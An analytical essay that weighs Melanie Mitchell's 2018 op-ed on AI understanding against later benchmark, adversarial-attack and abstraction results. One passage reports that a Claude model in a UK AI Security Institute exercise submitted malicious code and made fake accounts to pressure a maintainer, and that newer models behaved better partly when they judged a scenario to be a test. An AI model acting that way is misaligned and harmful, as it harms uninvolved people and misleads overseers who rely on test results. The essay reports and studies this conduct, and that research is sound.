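In the July 2026 Quanta Magazine interview, Strogatz reminded Mitchell that she had once told him such machines could not transfer their brilliance to any other domain. She replied that the Atari program had learned a single game, whereas LLMs are "trained on everything", so in some sense they don't have to transfer anything. She added that she did not know how to talk about transfer for such a model, especially in mathematics. This is a reasonable objection to counting every success as transfer, but it weakens the op-ed's complaint just as much,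 because nobody can show that a model fails on new problems without knowing which problems are new to it.

The closest thing to a way around this is to test models on newly invented games. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games made for the test. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. At the launch in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

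By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the perfect score, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

A setup is the software between the model and the game. It can determine how the model receives the state of the game, how much of the earlier play stays available to it, and how its output becomes a move. The standard setup allows a fairer comparison between companies because their models all use the same one, but the adapted setup better shows what Astra can do with software that suits it.

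The model's share of the credit for the extra 30 points depends on what the adaptation does. In the same interview, Mitchell distinguished competence from performance. A student may be able to solve a problem and still freeze in the exam. If the standard setup merely discards notes that Astra needs, 70.3% understates its competence. But if the adapted software contains advice on how to explore an unfamiliar game, some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote it.

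Either way, the op-ed's description no longer fits the best systems. Developers had eight months in which they could have trained models on similar games, so the test may have been more familiar to the November models than to the March ones. Even so, a system that reaches 70% is far more adaptable than a program that fails when the paddle is raised. The systems that reached 70% are general-purpose models of the kind Mitchell doubted, and they aren't based on Kansky and colleagues' causal model.

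### Deliberate attacks

The op-ed's most vivid adversarial example, an input altered to fool a model, is a stop sign with a few inconspicuous stickers that a driver would still recognize. Mitchell wrote that a car's vision system could mistake it for a yield sign. In the best-known experiment of the study she cites, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018) by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, the program classified the altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The program only classified pictures of signs, but a self-driving car that made the same mistake might not stop.

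A model can do well on images with ordinary damage, such as blur or fog, and still be easy to fool, because an attacker looks for the change that does the most harm. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4V and GPT-4o on images that had fooled other models. GPT-4V answered 85% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 90%. GPT-4o named objects correctly 98% of the time but was right on only 54% of questions about their relative positions.

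These results are encouraging, but the attacks were designed for other models, not the ones being tested. An attacker who can study the target has a better chance. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports that an open LLaVA model without special protection had no meaningful robustness to stronger attacks. So attackers could still fool multimodal models in 2025, though attacks designed for other models often failed against the better ones.

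*Robust-LLaVA* also reports that CLIP, a widely used image-processing component not hardened against attacks, gave the best results on ordinary damage such as noise and blur, ahead of the hardened components. If weakness to attacks and weakness to ordinary damage both came from a lack of understanding, as Mitchell argues, one would expect resistance to both to improve together.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered a rival explanation a few months after the op-ed, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They suggested that networks pick up faint patterns that people can't see but that do help to predict what is in a picture, and that attacks work by changing those patterns.

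To test this, they slightly changed photographs so that a network mistook, for example, a dog for a cat, and then labelled the photograph "cat". To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled. They trained a new network only on these photographs, and it still classified ordinary photographs correctly about 63% of the time, with ten categories to choose from. The network could hardly have learned to recognise cats from the visible dogs, so it must have used the faint patterns, which must carry real information about cats.

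A companion experiment used training images that mostly left out the faint patterns. Networks trained on these images in the usual way became much harder to fool, even though nobody had given them common sense or a concept of a cat.

This is a serious problem for the op-ed's inference that programs are susceptible to attack because they lack understanding. Changing the training images made them less susceptible without giving them any understanding. The experiments better fit a weaker claim, that these programs don't process images the way people do. People who know what a stop sign is for also know that a sticker doesn't change its meaning, but a network that relies on patterns invisible to people lacks that protection.

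People can be fooled in a similar way. Two equal lines can look unequal to someone who has just measured them, and nobody concludes that the person doesn't understand length. Being fooled by a carefully chosen input is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks understanding. Ilyas and colleagues experimented on image classifiers, so it is less certain that their explanation holds for today's multimodal models.

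### Trusting limited systems

Mitchell thought the most dangerous aspect of AI systems was that "we will trust them too much and give them too much autonomy" without fully knowing their limits. Two episodes from 2026 each illustrate one half of that warning, and the second goes beyond what she had in mind.

The first is about trust. Before the US midterm elections in November, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says the web version gave comparable results. This is very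 close to Mitchell's worry, because the answers are fluent and a voter who relies on a wrong one may miss a deadline. An out-of-date source is enough to cause such an error, even without a deep failure of understanding.

The second is about autonomy. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

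Mitchell's advice not to give AI systems too much autonomy applies here, but her reason for it applies less well. She feared systems too stupid for the jobs people gave them, whereas this one was capable enough to run a campaign against a stranger. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful, so a failure to recognise harm does not fully explain the attacks.

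Someone who knows that an act is harmful and does it anyway doesn't usually lack understanding, and better comprehension alone would not make a system with that gap between answer and action safe. One could still read the gap as a failure of understanding. In the interview with Strogatz, Mitchell said that a chatbot can write a coherent short story and then fail in strange ways on questions about it, and suggested that deep understanding may mean understanding along many such dimensions at once. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also more often described the situation as a test, so their better conduct may not carry over to cases they take to be real.

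## Common sense, abstraction and the case against bigger networks

Mitchell thought the failures in reading, vision and games happened because machines had little common sense and could not form abstract concepts. Researchers have built tests of both abilities, which check her explanation more directly than showing a machine a stop sign with stickers on it.

### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing common sense with pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two. He called them Winograd schemas, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In the best-known pair, one sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the other ends with "small" instead. "It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The grammar allows either reading of each sentence, so it seemed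 that a reader could choose correctly only by knowing how objects fit into containers.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* how Levesque hoped to rule out shortcuts. A sentence about a racecar that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast doesn't qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. A program also sees only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so one that always chooses the nearest noun, for example, is right only half the time, while people score about 95%.

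When the op-ed appeared in November 2018, machines had barely begun to beat chance. The best of six programs in a 2016 contest got 58% on a related set of pronoun questions. The first system to do better than guessing on the original set reached 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Kocijan's system reached 72.5% in May 2019, and that November a system based on the language model RoBERTa reached 90.1%. Both used networks trained first to predict missing words in a large amount of text and then to answer pronoun questions. Mitchell was right that decades of work had brought little progress on this kind of common sense, but these systems closed most of the gap within a year.

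The next test, WinoGrande, has about 44,000 similar problems written by crowdworkers, minus those that a filter found too easy to guess. People score 94% on it, the best model of 2019 scored 79.1%, and GPT-4 scored 87.5%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) write in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did surprisingly well on SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests that includes Winograd schemas.

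Douglas Hofstadter, Mitchell's former adviser, warned in 2011 that engineers would find clever brute-force tricks for the challenge without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create or promote the test, now think he was right. About 13.6% of the sentences were easy to solve by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which is easy because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. The answers may also have been in the training data. *WinoWhat* found that every model tested did worse on reworded WinoGrande sentences, even though the original sentences rarely appeared in the training text. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain the drop, so the models must have depended on something in the wording.

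Kocijan and colleagues conclude that a machine need not use common sense to solve a problem just because people do. By that reasoning, a high Winograd score doesn't refute Mitchell. But the argument is risky for her side, because critics can say the same of any test once a machine passes it. The fair response is to check whether the same models fail on other questions that need the same knowledge.

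### Questions written to catch models out

Two of Kocijan's co-authors, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, did this with GPT-3 in 2020 and collected answers that were nonsensical or plainly wrong. Later testers turned the idea into benchmarks. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many with a trick in the wording. According to SimpleBench, nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 81.9%, just below the human average, according to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*.

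The claim in that title no longer held by September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's record of the scores. The models' lead over people means little, since each of the nine people answered only 25 questions and chance alone could move the human average by two or three points. It matters more that the score doubled on questions chosen because models got them wrong.

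A question that spread in early 2026 shows the kind of mistake that remained. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times and never got the right answer. Adding facts about the user, including where the car was parked, raised the score to 30%. Telling the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering raised it to 85%.

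With the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials, according to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). But when the instruction was part of a long prompt like those companies use in their products, the model was right at most 30% of the time. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) found that Gemini and DeepSeek made the same mistake when the car wash was 50 metres away. It attributes this to "salience bias", meaning that the models base their answer mainly on the stated distance and overlook the unstated need for a car.

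The models evidently had the relevant knowledge, since they used it when a prompt made them state the goal. As with the five-legged dog, they had failed to apply what they knew. None of the trials included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and the question is now so well known that a right answer from either would prove little.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested reliability on easy questions more broadly. It used 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2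 Astra had the best score, 92.4%.

A strict rule like this makes rare errors look common. A person or model that answers correctly 97% of the time, with errors at random, gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers also involved visual perception, so they are better evidence about models' vision than about their common sense.

### A grid puzzle and the rules behind the answers

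To test abstraction, Mitchell and her colleagues wrote their own puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains several shapes, and the second is missing the highest and lowest. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." That rule is an abstraction because it works whatever the size, colour or number of the shapes.

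For *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell chose 16 simple concepts, such as "above and below" and "same and different", and wrote ten puzzles for each. Each puzzle had three test grids, for a total of 480. They reasoned that anyone who has grasped a concept should recognise it in most of its variations. The 415 human participants saw the grids as pictures, while GPT-4 received them as rows of digits, one digit for each colour. Both had three attempts at each grid.

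In 2023 Mitchell's view of abstraction still looked right. Averaged over the 16 concepts, people solved 91% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 19%. A program from a 2020 competition, which searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, solved 51%. The researchers excluded 67 people who wrote empty or nonsensical explanations or failed very easy puzzles. This probably raised the human average a little, but not enough to matter given the 72-point gap.

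Two years later, a model outscored people on the same 480 grids. Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, tested three reasoning models on them in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). With one attempt at each grid, OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1%, against 73% for people. The models also had to state the rule they had found, and the researchers judged by hand whether it was the intended rule, a different rule that happened to fit the examples, or wrong.

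On the puzzle about the top and bottom shapes, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the intended rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the digit that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted every example, but the digits were arbitrary labels, and the rule produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the values that occurred least often, which happened to give the correct answer.

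About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is closer to 9% without the rules the team could not classify. These results are good evidence that a high score can overstate how often a model uses the abstraction a puzzle is about, but weaker evidence that machines and people differ, because people never saw the digits. People shown rows of numbers might also start sorting them, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

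When the grids were shown as pictures, the scores had the opposite problem and understated what o3 had worked out. It solved only 5.6% of them, or 29.2% when it could write and run Python code, but with Python it stated the intended rule for 40%.

The team also replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves every puzzle unchanged. GPT-5.2's score fell from about 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from about 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set. The drop suggests that some of the model's success depended on the familiar digits, though unusual symbols may just be harder for it to keep track of.

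Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen very fast, from 3% for o3, reported by Chollet and colleagues in May 2025, to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Beger and colleagues tested no models that recent, so their figure of a quarter for answers that rest on shortcuts may not apply to Astra. A shortcut that fits the examples often gives the wrong result on the test grid, as Gemini's did, so a system that relied on shortcuts would struggle to reach 95%. Swapping the digits for symbols would be an easy way to check.

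In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, to avoid using puzzles the models might have already seen. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. Each puzzle had ten test grids, and every model solved all ten in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen3.5-27B had either found or missed each rule completely, it would have solved all ten grids in close to 63% of the puzzles. It seems the model often had a rule that worked for only some grids, or made mistakes applying a correct one.

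### Did bigger networks do it?

Mitchell wrote in the op-ed that progress would probably not come from "ever bigger networks" and larger data sets. Much of what followed seems to refute this. The jump in performance on Winograd schemas came from networks trained on large amounts of text, and Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that language generation improves dramatically as developers enlarge the model and its training data. By 2022 some researchers had adopted the slogan "Scale is all you need". In July 2026 Strogatz asked Mitchell what had surprised her most, and she told Quanta Magazine it was how far AI had got "just by training these models on huge amounts of human-generated language and images".

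That is close to a concession. But "just" leaves out other changes developers made. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. They also trained models to write out their reasoning and gave them tools such as a Python interpreter. The results of Mondorf and colleagues help separate the effects of these changes from those of size, because they cover small and large versions of the same models. The number after each name is the model's number of adjustable connections, in billions.

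| Model family | Smaller version (% of grids solved) | Larger version (% of grids solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8B: 4.0 | 32B: 10.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B: 28.1 | 120B: 45.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 32.9 | 27B: 63.5 |

Within each family the larger model did better, so size helped. But Qwen3.5-27B scored six times as high as the slightly larger Qwen3-32B, from the previous generation. Something besides size must explain that gap, and it could be better training methods, more data or both. The comparison therefore supports Mitchell's doubts about bigger networks more than her doubts about larger data sets.

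Beger and colleagues also found that reasoning models scored much higher than the three models they tried that did not write out their reasoning. Allowing o3 to reason more raised its score on the digit puzzles from 68.3% to 77.1%.

Mitchell has a reasonable case that size alone was not enough, but her proposed alternative has held up less well. She wanted the field to step back and study human cognition, and none of the three additions clearly came from such study. Reinforcement learning has roots in psychologists' work on how animals learn from rewards, but that work is decades older than the op-ed and hardly counts as a new insight. Written-out reasoning resembles what a pupil does on scrap paper, but trying it required no new theory of the mind. Mitchell herself told Strogatz that earlier attempts to build human psychology into AI had not succeeded the way learning from data has.

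Cognitive science has been more useful for testing AI than for building it, and Mitchell now emphasises its use in testing. Her example is Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner was out of sight or didn't know the answer, because the horse was reading people's faces. Asking o3 for its rule as well as its answer is the same type of test.

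### Do they understand?

The case that LLMs understand begins with the argument that predicting text well requires knowledge of the world. The Yale Review essay gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". Likely next words include "deserved" and "expected", which are much easier to predict if one knows what grades are and what students hope for. No network can memorise every possible sentence. According to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, a network that learns to predict text well therefore learns a "world model", which includes people's hopes and motives.

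This doesn't follow automatically, because word statistics can produce surprisingly good results. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which the language model BERT judged which of two statements fitted an argument almost as well as people did. BERT relied partly on words such as "not", and when researchers removed those clues, its score fell to roughly chance.

Evidence from inside the models makes the argument much stronger. Mondorf and colleagues found that the models they studied grouped puzzles by what happens to the objects, such as moving, removing or recolouring them, even when the pictures and exact rules were quite different. This is abstraction in the ordinary sense of the word. The models did not group puzzles mainly by broader concepts, such as "inside and outside", and the grouping doesn't prove that they use it to reach their answers. Still, together with the results on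 new games and open mathematical problems, this finding makes it hard to defend the view that LLMs only match surface features.

Mitchell has since moved some way from that view. In their March 2023 paper, she and Krakauer write that human understanding rests on concepts, meaning mental models of things, situations and causes, and that LLMs of the time lacked the abilities these concepts give people. But they treat the larger question of machine understanding as open. They cite a 2022 survey in which 51% of 480 language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. They also suggest that statistical prediction at the scale of LLMs might count as a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

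In *Jagged Intelligence*, three years later, she again stresses the differences, writing that LLMs have no body, no curiosity and no stake in what happens, and that their strange errors show that whatever world models they may have "are not like ours". These are good reasons to expect an LLM to learn differently from a child. Whether they rule out understanding depends on what is being understood. An LLM has never felt a tickle, an example from the 2023 paper, but understanding why a large trophy won't fit in a small suitcase doesn't require having felt anything. We would also expect strange errors from a system whose world model has gaps, as well as from one with no world model.

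In July 2026 Mitchell told Strogatz about a philosopher who had divided understanding into 25 types, and said she was not sure there was any single notion of "real" understanding. Her suggestion that understanding has many dimensions fits the evidence better than the op-ed's single barrier. For example, a model can understand how objects fit into containers but miss that a person has to bring the car to a car wash.
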